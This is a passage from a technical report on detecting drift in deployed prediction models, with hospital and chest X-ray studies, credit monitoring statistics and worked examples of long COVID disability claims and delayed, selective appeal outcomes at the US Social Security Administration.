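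The source of the labels may also explain why only the kidney models stayed calibrated. Labels for kidney injury came from standard clinical criteria, while those for sepsis and delirium came from the diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge. If coding habits change, the labels change even if the patients do not. Kidney injury was also about ten times as common as the other two conditions, so the estimates of its calibration were less noisy. To test the effects of sample size and incidence, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues randomly reduced the kidney injury data in one experiment and lowered the condition's incidence to match that of delirium in another. Neither experiment changed the inputs or the source of the labels, and comparisons between hospitals can only suggest whether those mattered. Labels for disability claims are more like those for sepsis and delirium, because they also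 depend on what a person recorded.

### The model that identifies long COVID

Researchers with the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a US database of medical records, had to rebuild a model for finding long COVID patients. They developed the first version in 2021, when long COVID had no agreed definition or diagnosis code, so they used attendance at a specialist long COVID clinic as a proxy for having the condition. Three hospital sites identified 597 such patients, and the full training and test data came from 97,995 COVID-19 patients at those sites.

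The first design started from the date of a patient's first recorded infection. It left out the 45 days before and after that date, to avoid confusing acute COVID-19 with its after-effects, and then looked for diagnoses and prescriptions that were new since the infection. A 2026 review, *Immunological Mechanisms and Machine Learning Applications in Post-COVID-19 Syndrome*, reports that the design's three versions had AUROCs of 0.92 for all patients, 0.90 for those who had been in hospital with COVID-19 and 0.85 for those who had not.

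These scores measured how well the model recognised people who reached a clinic, which is not quite the same as having long COVID. Two of the three clinics belonged to lung departments, which may have led the model to favour patients with breathing problems. Frequent visits to a doctor were among its strongest predictors, so it may have missed people with poor access to care. A disability model trained on past allowances has a similar problem if some claimants were better able than others to collect evidence.

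Crosskey, McIntee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Re-engineering a machine learning phenotype to adapt to the changing COVID-19 landscape* that home testing, missing documentation and reinfections made the model's first design unsuitable for the later years of the pandemic. The design depended on an infection date as its starting point, and the records often had no such date for people who tested positive at home. When someone had two infections, the model ignored the second and could mistake its acute symptoms for long COVID.

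The new model doesn't need an infection date. It divides each patient's history into overlapping 100-day periods, with a new one starting every 30 days, and gives each period its own probability of long COVID. It excludes data from 7 days before to 28 days after any recorded infection, including reinfections.

The researchers also made the labels stricter. A single diagnosis code might be a mistake, or a doctor might have entered it while ruling the illness out, so the researchers required at least two long COVID codes or two visits to a specialist clinic. This gave them 36,238 patients with long COVID. They added 36,507 patients without a label, for a total of 72,745 training records. They removed the codes for COVID-19 and long COVID from the inputs because a model could otherwise score well just by detecting those codes. The remaining inputs were 200 other diagnoses, age, sex and the number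 of visits.

The new model's AUROC was 0.90, about the same as before, although it could now assess many more people. At a cut-off of 0.9, it identified 83% of the labelled patients and flagged 16% of the unlabelled ones. Some of that 16% probably had undiagnosed long COVID, so the false alarm rate is hard to know.

The researchers ran the model on the records of 5,875,065 patients with signs of COVID-19 between January 2020 and June 2023, and it flagged 17.9% of them. To estimate the false positive rate, they ran it on the same patients' records from 2018 and 2019, when nobody could have had long COVID, and it flagged 7.5%. Subtracting 7.5% from 17.9% gave an estimated prevalence of 10.4%, well below the 16.3% that the study of 58 hospitals found with a different algorithm.

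The subtraction is only a rough correction. If π is the true share of patients with long COVID, s is the share of them that the model catches, and f is the false-alarm rate among everyone else, then

flagged share = π × s + (1 − π) × f

Solving for π with s = 0.83 and f = 0.075 gives (0.179 − 0.075) / (0.83 − 0.075), or about 13.8%. This estimate could also be too high if a single high score was enough to flag a patient. January 2020 to June 2023 contains about 40 of the 100-day periods, compared with about 22 in the two earlier years, so a healthy person would have had more chances of a false alarm in the later data. False alarms could also have become more or less common as people's use of health care changed.

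Testing against old records is still useful, and an agency could do it without new labels. If it built a model to find long COVID claims that lack a code, it could run the model on claims from 2018, and every claim the model flagged would be a false alarm.

The new model still doesn't use free text, which would matter a great deal for disability because doctors mostly describe post-exertional malaise and brain fog there and rarely record them as diagnosis codes. Castro, Gainer and colleagues addressed the label problem differently by comparing a record-based model with the symptoms that patients reported themselves. They concluded that the model could accurately select patients with particular sets of symptoms. This suggests that coded records carry some information about symptoms without their own codes, but it leaves open whether a model could estimate how severely those symptoms limit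 a person's work.

Crosskey and colleagues cite changes in testing, record-keeping and reinfection as reasons for rebuilding the model, not a fall in its AUROC. An AUROC calculated only on patients with a recorded infection could have stayed high while the share of patients the model could assess shrank.

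## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

The hospital researchers could compare their models' scores with outcomes, but disability agencies and lenders have to wait months for outcomes. A credit model might estimate the chance that a customer will default within 12 months, so a bank needs a year to check the estimate, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Banks therefore also test whether current customers resemble those in the training data. These tests need only the model's inputs, so a disability agency could run them as soon as claims arrive.

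### Windows, statistic and threshold

To monitor inputs, the agency compares data from a current window, such as the latest quarter, with data from an earlier reference window. It chooses both windows, a statistic that measures how much they differ, and a threshold at which the statistic sets off an alarm.

The reference window can stay fixed or move forward. Solozobov (2026) kept it fixed in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, training a logistic regression on consumer loans from 2008 and comparing each later year, up to 2018, with 2008. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors were above their thresholds every year because borrowers and lending standards had changed. Adding artificial noise to three of the inputs raised the combined alarm level only in 2011. From 2012, the level was already at its maximum, so it could not rise in response to a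 new problem.

A rolling reference window, which moves forward with the current one, avoids this but can miss slow drift. In a hypothetical case, long COVID's share of claims grows by a tenth of a percentage point each quarter until it reaches 1%. Comparing each quarter with the one before would show only small changes, so an agency can also compare it with 2019, which would reveal the new illness. It can also compare each winter with the previous winter, so that seasonal illness does not count as drift.

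A longer current window contains more claims, which makes small changes easier to detect, but it also delays the alarm.

### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI). For a single input, such as a diagnosis code or an income band, let qⱼ be the share of reference cases at level j and Pⱼ the share of current cases. Then

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

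Both factors in each term have the same sign, so any change in a share adds to the index. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, expresses the index as the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* uses 0.2 instead of 0.25. These thresholds don't adjust for the number of cases or the number of levels, both of which affect how much the index varies by chance.

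Suppose the invented agency, with its 100,000 claims a quarter, monitors whether a claim contains the term "long COVID". No claim in the reference window does, so q is zero and the index is infinite. Analysts often avoid this by setting a small floor, here 0.01%. The term now appears in 1,000 claims, or 1%:

PSI = (0.01 − 0.0001) ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + (0.99 − 0.9999) ln(0.99 / 0.9999)

PSI = 0.0456 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.046

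The term has become a hundred times as common, but the index is less than half the usual alarm level of 0.1, because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the increase, 4.6, by the change in the share, which is only about 0.01. With this floor, the term would have to appear in about 1,900 claims a quarter for the index to reach 0.1.

The result also depends on the floor, which is an arbitrary constant. With a floor of one in ten million, the same claims would give an index of 0.115, which is enough to set off the alarm. The choice of floor can therefore determine whether anyone looks into the new illness.

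The index is even smaller if the agency monitors only impairment codes. In the earlier invented example, long COVID raised the number of claims under code 1360 from 250 to 1,250. If the agency has 100,000 claims each quarter, the index for that code is about 0.016. If examiners instead spread the 1,000 additional claims over ten codes that already had 2,000 claims each, the index is about 0.00005 for each code.

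A simple count of new terms would work better here. The agency could list every term that appeared in no more than 10 claims in the reference quarter and now appears in at least 100. "Long COVID" would be on the list as soon as it appeared in 100 claims. An employee would have to separate it from new drug names and wording from new forms, but this takes little expertise.

A count of new terms must use the original text of the claims, because the model's inputs may already leave out words that were not in its training files. The count will still miss claimants who describe only familiar symptoms.

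### Large samples and repeated tests

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to simulate a threshold based on chance, as an alternative to a rule of thumb. An analyst draws many samples of the current size using the old shares, calculates the index for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. For a term whose true share is 0.01% of claims, the threshold is about 0.00004 with 100,000 claims. The observed 0.046 is roughly a thousand times as large, so this threshold would catch the new term.

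Unfortunately, with this many claims a test based on chance also catches trivial changes. One such test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It applies to inputs with a natural order, such as age, and uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F_reference(x) − F_current(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. For two samples of n cases each, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. That threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 cases but only 0.006 for 100,000.

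Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Treating the old shares as exact, they find a p-value of 0.15%, so a change this large would be very unlikely by chance. But few analysts would consider it important. Neither *Metric Hub*'s rule nor the one du Pisanie and colleagues quote would flag it, since the index is only 0.0001.

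*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) reports on real systems that predict sales. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in the study was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest statistics that measure the size of a change regardless of the number of cases. One is the relative change, |P − q| / q. Another is an effect size, |P − q| / √(q(1 − q)), which they average over the levels of an input, treating values above 0.1 as important. A third is the overlap between the two distributions. The table shows these statistics for the invented long COVID example and for their example of male customers.

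| Statistic | "Long COVID": 0.01% to 1% | Men: 50% to 50.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.046 | 0.0001 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| Relative change in the share | 99 | 0.01 |
| Average effect size | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The effect size works best on these two cases. With the same floor, it would exceed 0.1 once about 110 claims a quarter contained the term. The relative change also separates the cases clearly, but it would flag a misspelling that rose from one claim to five. The overlap is easy to explain to managers but barely changes when a new illness appears in 1% of claims.

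Frequent testing causes false alarms too. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that someone who checks a model every day at p < 0.05 will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. An agency that tests 500 inputs at the same level each quarter should expect about 25 false alarms each time, even if nothing has changed. The study proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs, but that monitor tracks calibration, so it needs known outcomes. The agency can use a stricter threshold for each input test, but it will then miss more real changes.

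### A classifier that separates old claims from new

Testing one input at a time can miss changes in the relations between inputs, as Lafrance and colleagues note. Suppose "fatigue" and "normal blood tests" each appear in 10% of claims in both windows, but the share of claims containing both rises from 1% to 5%. The index for each term is still zero.

A classifier two-sample test can detect such combinations. The analyst labels every reference claim "old" and every current claim "new", trains a classifier on half of the claims, and tests it on the other half. If the two windows have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance, which is 50% when the windows are the same size. Accuracy clearly above chance on the test half is evidence of drift.

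Suppose the term "long COVID" is the only difference between the 100,000 old and 100,000 new claims in the invented example. The best possible classifier would label the 1,000 claims containing the term "new" and the rest "old", and would be right on 101,000 of the 200,000 claims, or 50.5%. With 100,000 claims in the test half, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so the half point above chance is clear evidence of a change. With only 2,000 test claims, the standard error is 1.1 points and the test would probably miss the change.

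The classifier can also help explain an alarm, since the terms with the largest weights best separate old claims from new. The analyst must first remove anything that trivially reveals the date, such as a form number. Otherwise the classifier could be almost perfectly accurate even if the claimants had not changed.

### Tests on the model's own outputs

An agency can also compare the model's scores between time windows. This requires only one number per claim, and drift in an input that barely affects the score will rarely cause an alarm. The agency could use the population stability index on score bands, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, or the share of claims above the cut-off.

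Average uncertainty is another option. For a model that chooses between allowing and denying, the entropy of a score p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) monitors the average entropy of current cases minus the average for the reference window. A positive difference means the model's predictions have become less certain.

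Both checks give weak signals for the long COVID claims. If a fifth of all other claims score 0.12 or less and their scores have not changed, adding the 1,000 long COVID claims at 0.12 gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of only 0.008. This is statistically significant with 100,000 claims in each window, but it is close to the distance in the example of male customers. The model is wrong about many long COVID claims, but its scores for them are about as confident as its scores for familiar claims, so average entropy barely rises. A score of 0.12 has an entropy of about 0.37. If every other claim scores 0.1 or 0.9, their average entropy is 0.33, and the new claims raise the overall average by only 0.0004.

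Changes in the scores can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes that shift at once, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average prediction hardly moves. An analyst who checked only that average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable.

### Chest X-rays in the first COVID-19 wave

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested input and output monitoring on a real change, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. It compared the AUROC over time of a model for detecting 14 kinds of finding with the results of drift tests that used no labels.

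Raw images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to reduce each image to 512 numbers. For the output test, they used the model's 14 predictions instead, and a third test combined both. For all three tests, they measured the difference between the two windows with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares distributions of many numbers at once. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the images between the windows.

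For the pandemic, the researchers compared X-rays from rolling windows of time. Each comparison used 500 X-rays from a 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. When the hospitals took too few X-rays, the researchers lengthened the windows until they had 500.

The model's average AUROC across the findings stayed about the same through the first wave. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Radiologists could see the change because a previously uncommon lung pattern had rapidly become more common and patients with other illnesses were staying away.

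A stable AUROC does not show that the drift was harmless. The AUROC was an average over many findings, so the model could have become worse at detecting one of them without changing the average much. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, aggregate scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. The labels could also have been wrong, since software produced them from radiologists' written reports. But the model may have continued to work well on the findings it was built for.

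The researchers also measured how large a change had to be before the tests detected it. With 4,000 images per window, the combined test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined test. When they added more male patients, the combined test detected the change only at an extra 40% with 4,000 images per window, and with 500 it never came close to detecting it.

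The pandemic comparisons detected a shift with only 500 images per window, so COVID-19 must have changed the images greatly. A disability agency would find long COVID harder to detect. If it accounted for 1% of claims, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 such claims, and no single entry distinguishes them the way a lung pattern can distinguish a COVID-19 X-ray.

### Drift without harm

A drift alarm shows only that the cases have changed. The model may still be accurate, for example if the change is an increase in claims of a kind it already handles well. Conversely, long COVID can make the model wrong about 400 people in a quarter while the population stability index stays below 0.1, so a higher index doesn't necessarily mean greater harm.

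A change in how people record the data can also trigger an alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit for marketing. Each check adds an enquiry to the customer's credit file, which a scoring model may treat as a sign of risk even though the customer is no riskier than before.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the harm by reproducing the observed change in older cases whose correct outputs are known. They separate changes in the population from faults in the data. If a scanner fault has removed the exercise test from one file in ten, an analyst could delete the test from one old file in ten, run the model on the old files, and count the additional errors. If the test is missing because different people are applying, the analyst would instead give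 more weight to old claims from similar people. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved estimates of both current performance and the likely benefit of a repair.

This approach seems well suited to changes that involve familiar cases. For a new case type, the agency has no old examples to weight more heavily. It could insert "long COVID" into old files about back injuries, but the correct decisions for those files would still be about back injuries.

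### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach estimates the model's accuracy by averaging its confidence over all current claims. For a model that allows or denies claims at a cut-off of 0.5, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the claim's score. A claim that scores 0.12 is denied with a confidence of 0.88.

The estimate is sound if the model is calibrated on current cases. Let A be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be the confidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses this averaging step:

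if P(A = 1 | S) = S, then E[S] = E[P(A = 1 | S)] = P(A = 1)

The paper adds that the result holds "within calibration, not through drift". An agency can check calibration on old claims, but without new outcomes it has to assume that the calibration is still accurate.

For the 1,000 long COVID claims in the invented example, the assumption fails:

| | Implied by the scores | True figure |
|---|---|---|
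| Accuracy on long COVID claims | 88% | 60% |
| Wrong denials among them | 120 | 400 |
| Accuracy on all claims | 89.98% | 89.7% |

The last row assumes that the model is calibrated on all other claims. The estimate for the full caseload is off by less than 0.3 points, but it misses 280 of the 400 wrong denials.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies a version of this method and lists two conditions for it, calibrated scores and no concept drift. In preliminary experiments on other data, the estimates were less accurate under concept drift. Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that the estimates are usually too high in such cases, so an agency using the method tends to get reassuring results when it most needs a warning.

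*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant that depends less on exact calibration. The method uses old labelled cases to set a confidence threshold t, chosen so that the share of cases above t equals the model's accuracy, and then estimates accuracy on new cases as the share above the same t. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The estimate is reliable only if the share of cases above t still matches the model's accuracy after the shift, and a new illness can easily change that.

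Suppose the invented model is right on 90% of old claims, and 90% of them have a confidence above the 0.70 threshold. Every long COVID claim has a confidence of 0.88, which is also above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy for that group is 100%. The estimate for the full caseload rises from 90% to 90.1%, although the true figure has fallen. With a threshold of 0.90, the estimate for the long COVID group would be 0%. No threshold could give the correct 60%, because all the claims in this simplified group have the same score.

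### Disagreement between models

Researchers can also train several models on the same old data, each from a different random starting point, and measure how often they disagree on new cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the old data was not enough to determine the answers for those cases.

The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if the models' votes match the true frequencies on current claims. Suppose 70% of the models would allow each claim in a group, and 70% of those claims should be allowed. Two models picked at random disagree on a claim with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. One model picked at random is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. The condition is a form of calibration, applied to the whole set of models, and Garg and colleagues note that it seldom holds for deep networks on new kinds of data.

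Models trained on the same claims also tend to make the same mistakes. If every model gives "long COVID" a weight of zero and lowers the score for a normal X-ray, all of them will deny the 1,000 claims. Disagreement would then be zero, which would suggest perfect accuracy even though 40% of the denials are wrong.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to decide when to raise an alarm instead of to estimate accuracy. Their method, D3M, is meant to detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. It has three stages:

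1. Train a network whose last layer holds a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. Draw many versions of the last layer and calculate how often each disagrees with the deployed model on a sample of old cases. Record the highest rate, then repeat this for many samples to learn what is normal.
3. Calculate the highest rate of disagreement on new cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

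With that threshold, about 10% of samples should cause an alarm even if nothing has changed. The researchers tested the method on three datasets where a model was known to perform worse after the shift, using samples of 50 new cases. The table shows how often each test gave an alarm. Detectron is an earlier method that retrains models to disagree on the new cases.

| Test | Heart patients at other hospitals | A newly collected set of photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
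|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier test was best on the heart patients but useless on the photographs, where its 4% detection rate was below the expected rate of false alarms. Detectron was the more consistent of the two disagreement methods. D3M's main advantage is that it does not need the original training data after deployment, which could matter to an agency that wants to limit how long it keeps medical files. However, its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points in the detection rate on the heart patients.

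Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and checked it every half-year afterwards. Its performance barely changed, and D3M gave few false alarms. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the shift. The second shift was artificial, but together the tests check for both false alarms and missed shifts, which many studies of drift detection do not.

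In principle, sampling the weights could help detect drift caused by a new illness. If "long COVID" had its own input, the old claims would provide little information about its weight, and some sampled weights would be high enough to allow claims that the deployed model denies. But even if one draw reversed the decision on every long COVID claim, disagreement over the full caseload would rise by only one percentage point. The agency would be more likely to detect the drift if it could identify these claims and test them separately.

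D3M's proof linking disagreement to worse performance also assumes that the rule connecting inputs to correct outputs is the same before and after the shift. Its guarantees therefore cover covariate shift, with limits on how far the inputs move, but not concept drift.

### The limit on label-free detection

No improvement in these methods can remove the problem of concept drift. Here is an invented example in which P(X) stays the same and only P(Y|X) changes:

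- Before: 1,000 files contain "fatigue, normal blood tests", and 100 of them should be allowed.
- After: 1,000 files contain "fatigue, normal blood tests", and 400 of them should be allowed.

A monitor that uses only the inputs receives identical data in both cases, so it must give the same result. If the model denies all the files, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%.

The same reasoning applies to every method that uses no labels. If P(X) is unchanged, the distribution of any statistic calculated from the inputs is also unchanged, whatever has happened to P(Y|X). The model's scores, its confidence and its disagreement with other models are all calculated from the inputs, so monitoring them cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) when P(X) stays the same. Random sampling does not help either, because it adds no information about the correct outputs.

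Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans by changing the recorded outcomes but not the inputs. Even with 25% of the outcomes reversed, none of the four monitors' readings changed. Changing both inputs and outcomes produced the same readings as changing only the inputs. The companion study found the same pattern in about 590,000 card transactions. These results were guaranteed because the monitors never used the outcomes. They confirm that the software worked as intended, but are not independent evidence for the limit.

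Even when the inputs change, they may not show how much harm the change has caused. In the earlier invented example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the number of low-scoring claims fell to 160. Under covariate shift, 20% of those claims would still warrant an allowance, so denying them all would produce 32 wrong denials. Under label shift, half would warrant an allowance, so there would be 80 wrong denials. An agency with only the scores could not tell which figure was right.

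Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Unless the model is restricted, old labelled cases and new inputs determine its accuracy on new cases only if a further assumption fixes P(Y|X) for those cases. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the new inputs also occurred in the old data, and label shift is another. A method that is right under one assumption can be wrong under the other, so no single method works for every shift.

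Input tests are worth using because most real changes probably affect the inputs too. Long COVID brought new words, codes and combinations of symptoms, and input tests can pick up all of these. But they detect only changes in the inputs, so if SSA's April 2021 instruction changed decisions on files that looked the same as before, no input test could have shown it.

A small number of true labels, meaning correct outputs, can remove much of this uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a second model. The general idea is to estimate the error rate from the synthetic labels and then correct it with the true ones. In an invented example, the error rate for long COVID decisions is 12% when estimated from synthetic labels. Reviewers then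 decide 50 of the claims carefully and find 20 errors, compared with only six based on the synthetic labels. The 14 additional errors are 28% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 28% = 40%.

The method raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of the current error exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms that holds for any kind of shift, but this doesn't guarantee that the method will detect a harmful one. Long COVID raised the invented agency's overall error by only 0.3 percentage points, so with a tolerance of one point, the alarm would not go off unless the agency monitored those claims as a separate subgroup.

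## Detecting drift from late and incomplete outcomes

A disability agency can get labels from the examiner's initial decision, a quality review of that decision, a reconsideration, and a hearing. A later decision can correct an earlier mistake, but it takes longer to arrive and exists for fewer claims. Label delay is the time between a model's prediction and the outcome used to check it.

### How late each outcome arrives

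| Outcome | Average wait at SSA | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | 185 days (late 2026) | Valid claims that the examiner denied |
| Quality review | Depends on when the agency schedules it | Decisions that nobody picks for review |
| Reconsideration | A further 241 days (fiscal year 2025) | People who accept the first denial |
| Hearing | A further 266 days (October 2025 to April 2026) | People who give up before this stage |

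The figure for the initial wait comes from IBTimes UK, the one for reconsideration from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*, and the one for hearings from data the agency sent to Senator Collins.

The waits change a lot from year to year. The National Academy of Social Insurance puts the wait for an initial decision at 110 days in 2017 and 231 days as of August 2024. The second figure is an average for the fiscal year up to that month, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSA Response to Senator Warren Letter Dated September 5, 2025*. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that the average for fiscal year 2026 was 40 days shorter than two years earlier, which puts it at about 191 days. Hearing waits fell even more, from 450 days in fiscal year 2023 to 284 in 2025, while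 reconsideration waits rose from 213 days to 241. Hearing waits may grow again, because pending hearings rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 in the year to September 2026.

At the average processing times for fiscal year 2025, a claimant who went through all three levels would have waited 226 + 241 + 284 = 751 days, plus the time they took to file each appeal. This is a rough estimate, since the three averages describe different people in the same year, but it suggests that a claim scored by a model in January 2024 might not have a final label until 2026.

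Quality review can be the quickest check on an initial decision because the reviewer works from an existing file. For the same reason, it may miss a claim wrongly denied because nobody ordered a test. It also covers only the decisions that SSA selects, some of them with predictive models.

Linking outcomes to claims also takes time. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* describes a research file that follows Supplemental Security Income claims from filing through every level of appeal. SSA builds the file once a year, in about 200 steps that usually take two to four months. For claims filed in 2025, the 2026 report gives only preliminary estimates. A monitoring team could work from more recent transaction records, but it would still have to match decisions from different systems to the right claim.

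The labels that arrive first are also unrepresentative. SSA warns that allowance rates for recent years will probably fall as it finishes the remaining cases, because it generally processes allowances faster than denials. Suppose examiners will eventually allow 400 of the invented agency's 1,000 long COVID claims and deny the other 600. After six months they have issued 70% of the allowances (280) but only 40% of the denials (240). The allowance rate is then 54%, and it will fall to 40% as they decide the remaining claims, without any change in the claims or in how examiners judge them.

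Incomplete outcomes can look like drift. If the agency compares last year's completed claims with this year's half-completed ones, the allowance rate seems to have jumped. It should compare groups of claims at the same age, for example each quarter's claims nine months after filing. Even this comparison can mislead if the agency has sped up or slowed down one kind of decision in the meantime.

Some final labels have little to do with whether the claim was valid. In SSA's tables, denials include cases that ended because the claimant appealed too late or missed the hearing. A person with long COVID might miss a hearing because of the illness behind the claim, and this would be recorded as a denial in the research file.

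### Who appeals

Labels are selective when earlier decisions or the people affected determine which cases have them, as happens with appeals. For disabled-worker claims filed from 2014 to 2023, the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* gives an average final award rate of 29%. About 2% of applicants received their award at reconsideration and 7% at a hearing, so nearly a third of awards came after an initial denial. A model trained or checked only on initial decisions would have the wrong label for all of these people, if the later decisions were right and their health had not changed.

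In the same figures, roughly 80 of every 100 applicants did not receive an award at the initial level, and about nine of those 80 received one later on appeal. By contrast, NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), from an association of claimants' representatives, reports that judges allowed 51% of claims at hearings in 2024. Neither rate is the share of initial denials that were wrong, because the first includes people who never appealed as if they had been correctly denied, and the second excludes them.

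To see how much this matters, let e be the share of denials that are wrong. Let a₁ be the chance that a wrongly denied person appeals, and a₀ the chance that a correctly denied person does. If appeals always reach the right answer, the reversal rate is

R = e·a₁ / (e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₀)

Suppose the invented agency denies all 1,000 long COVID claims, including the 400 valid ones. Half of the wrongly denied people (200) and a quarter of the others (150) appeal, for a total of 350 appeals. Reviewers reverse 200 of them, so the reversal rate is 57%, although only 40% of all 1,000 denials were wrong.

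An agency could not calculate the 40% from the reversal rate alone. If wrongly and correctly denied people were equally likely to appeal, 57% of the denials would have been wrong. If the wrongly denied were four times as likely to appeal, the figure would be 25%. The agency knows how many people appealed, but not how many of those who did not appeal had valid claims.

Without data on who gives up, it is unclear whether long COVID makes people with strong claims more or less likely to appeal. Fatigue and trouble concentrating make it harder to complete forms and meet a deadline, so the sickest people may be the least likely to appeal. But patient groups might help people with strong claims to do so.

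### When the model affects its own labels

A model can also change the labels that the agency later uses to check it. In the simplest case, the agency denies every claim that scores below 0.5 and nobody else looks at the file. Unless the claimant appeals, the agency has no independent decision to compare with the model's. It would therefore find few errors among its denials, and the model would seem more accurate as fewer people appealed.

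The influence can be more subtle if examiners see the score while deciding each claim. Suppose that, without the score, they would allow 300 of the 400 valid long COVID claims and none of the others. The model denies all 1,000 claims, so it would match 700 of their decisions. But a score of 0.12 makes examiners doubtful, and they allow only 100, so the model now matches 900. Its measured accuracy rises from 70% to 90% because the score led examiners to make more mistakes, while its accuracy against the correct decisions is still 60%.

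A fast-track model such as QDD has a weaker effect of this kind because it changes the order of decisions, not the legal standard. It can still change which labels arrive first. If long COVID claims score low and stay in the ordinary queue, they will be scarce in any early check of the model, even if examiners decide every one correctly.

The Social Security Administration's plans would give software more influence over the record of a decision. According to its performance report for fiscal years 2025 to 2027, the agency plans to expand its use of IMAGEN, a tool for searching medical records, and to add AI-written summaries to it. It also intends to develop AI systems that help draft dispositions. If an examiner and a reviewer start from the same summary, and it leaves out an abnormal test, their agreement is poor evidence that the decision was right.

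The agency could measure the score's influence by hiding it from examiners for a random 5% of claims. Because the claims are chosen at random, the agency could fairly compare decisions on them with decisions on the rest. In the invented case, examiners would allow 30% of claims without the score and 10% with it. But 5% of the 1,000 long COVID claims is only 50 a quarter, and hiding the score would do nothing about mistakes that examiners make by themselves.

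### What a rising reversal rate shows

Suppose the reversal rate for long COVID claims rises from 45% to 55% while the rate for other claims stays flat. The rise means that later decision-makers disagreed with a larger share of the denials that reached them. Initial decisions on long COVID may have got worse, but the rise alone doesn't establish that.

According to SSA figures reported by NOSSCR, judges allowed 51% of claims in 2024, up from 45% in 2023, while allowance rates at the two earlier levels remained fairly steady. The rise is hard to explain. State agencies may have wrongly denied more claims, or judges may have become more generous, people with weak claims may have stopped appealing, or lawyers may have brought better evidence.

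Worsening health is another common reason for a reversal. DisabilitySecrets' *What Are My Chances of Winning a Social Security Disability Appeal?* points out that many applicants deteriorate physically or mentally while they wait for a hearing, so the first decision may have been right when it was made. Worsening health probably doesn't explain the rise in 2024, though, because claimants had less time to deteriorate. The average wait for a hearing fell by 108 days between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, while the waits at the two earlier levels grew by only 31 days combined.

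Hearing outcomes also vary by state. DisabilitySecrets reports that claimants won more than 65% of hearings in Hawaii, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Oregon in 2025, but less than 50% in Kansas and Arkansas. If a larger share of long COVID appeals came from the first group of states and a smaller share from the second, their national reversal rate would rise even if no judge decided cases differently.

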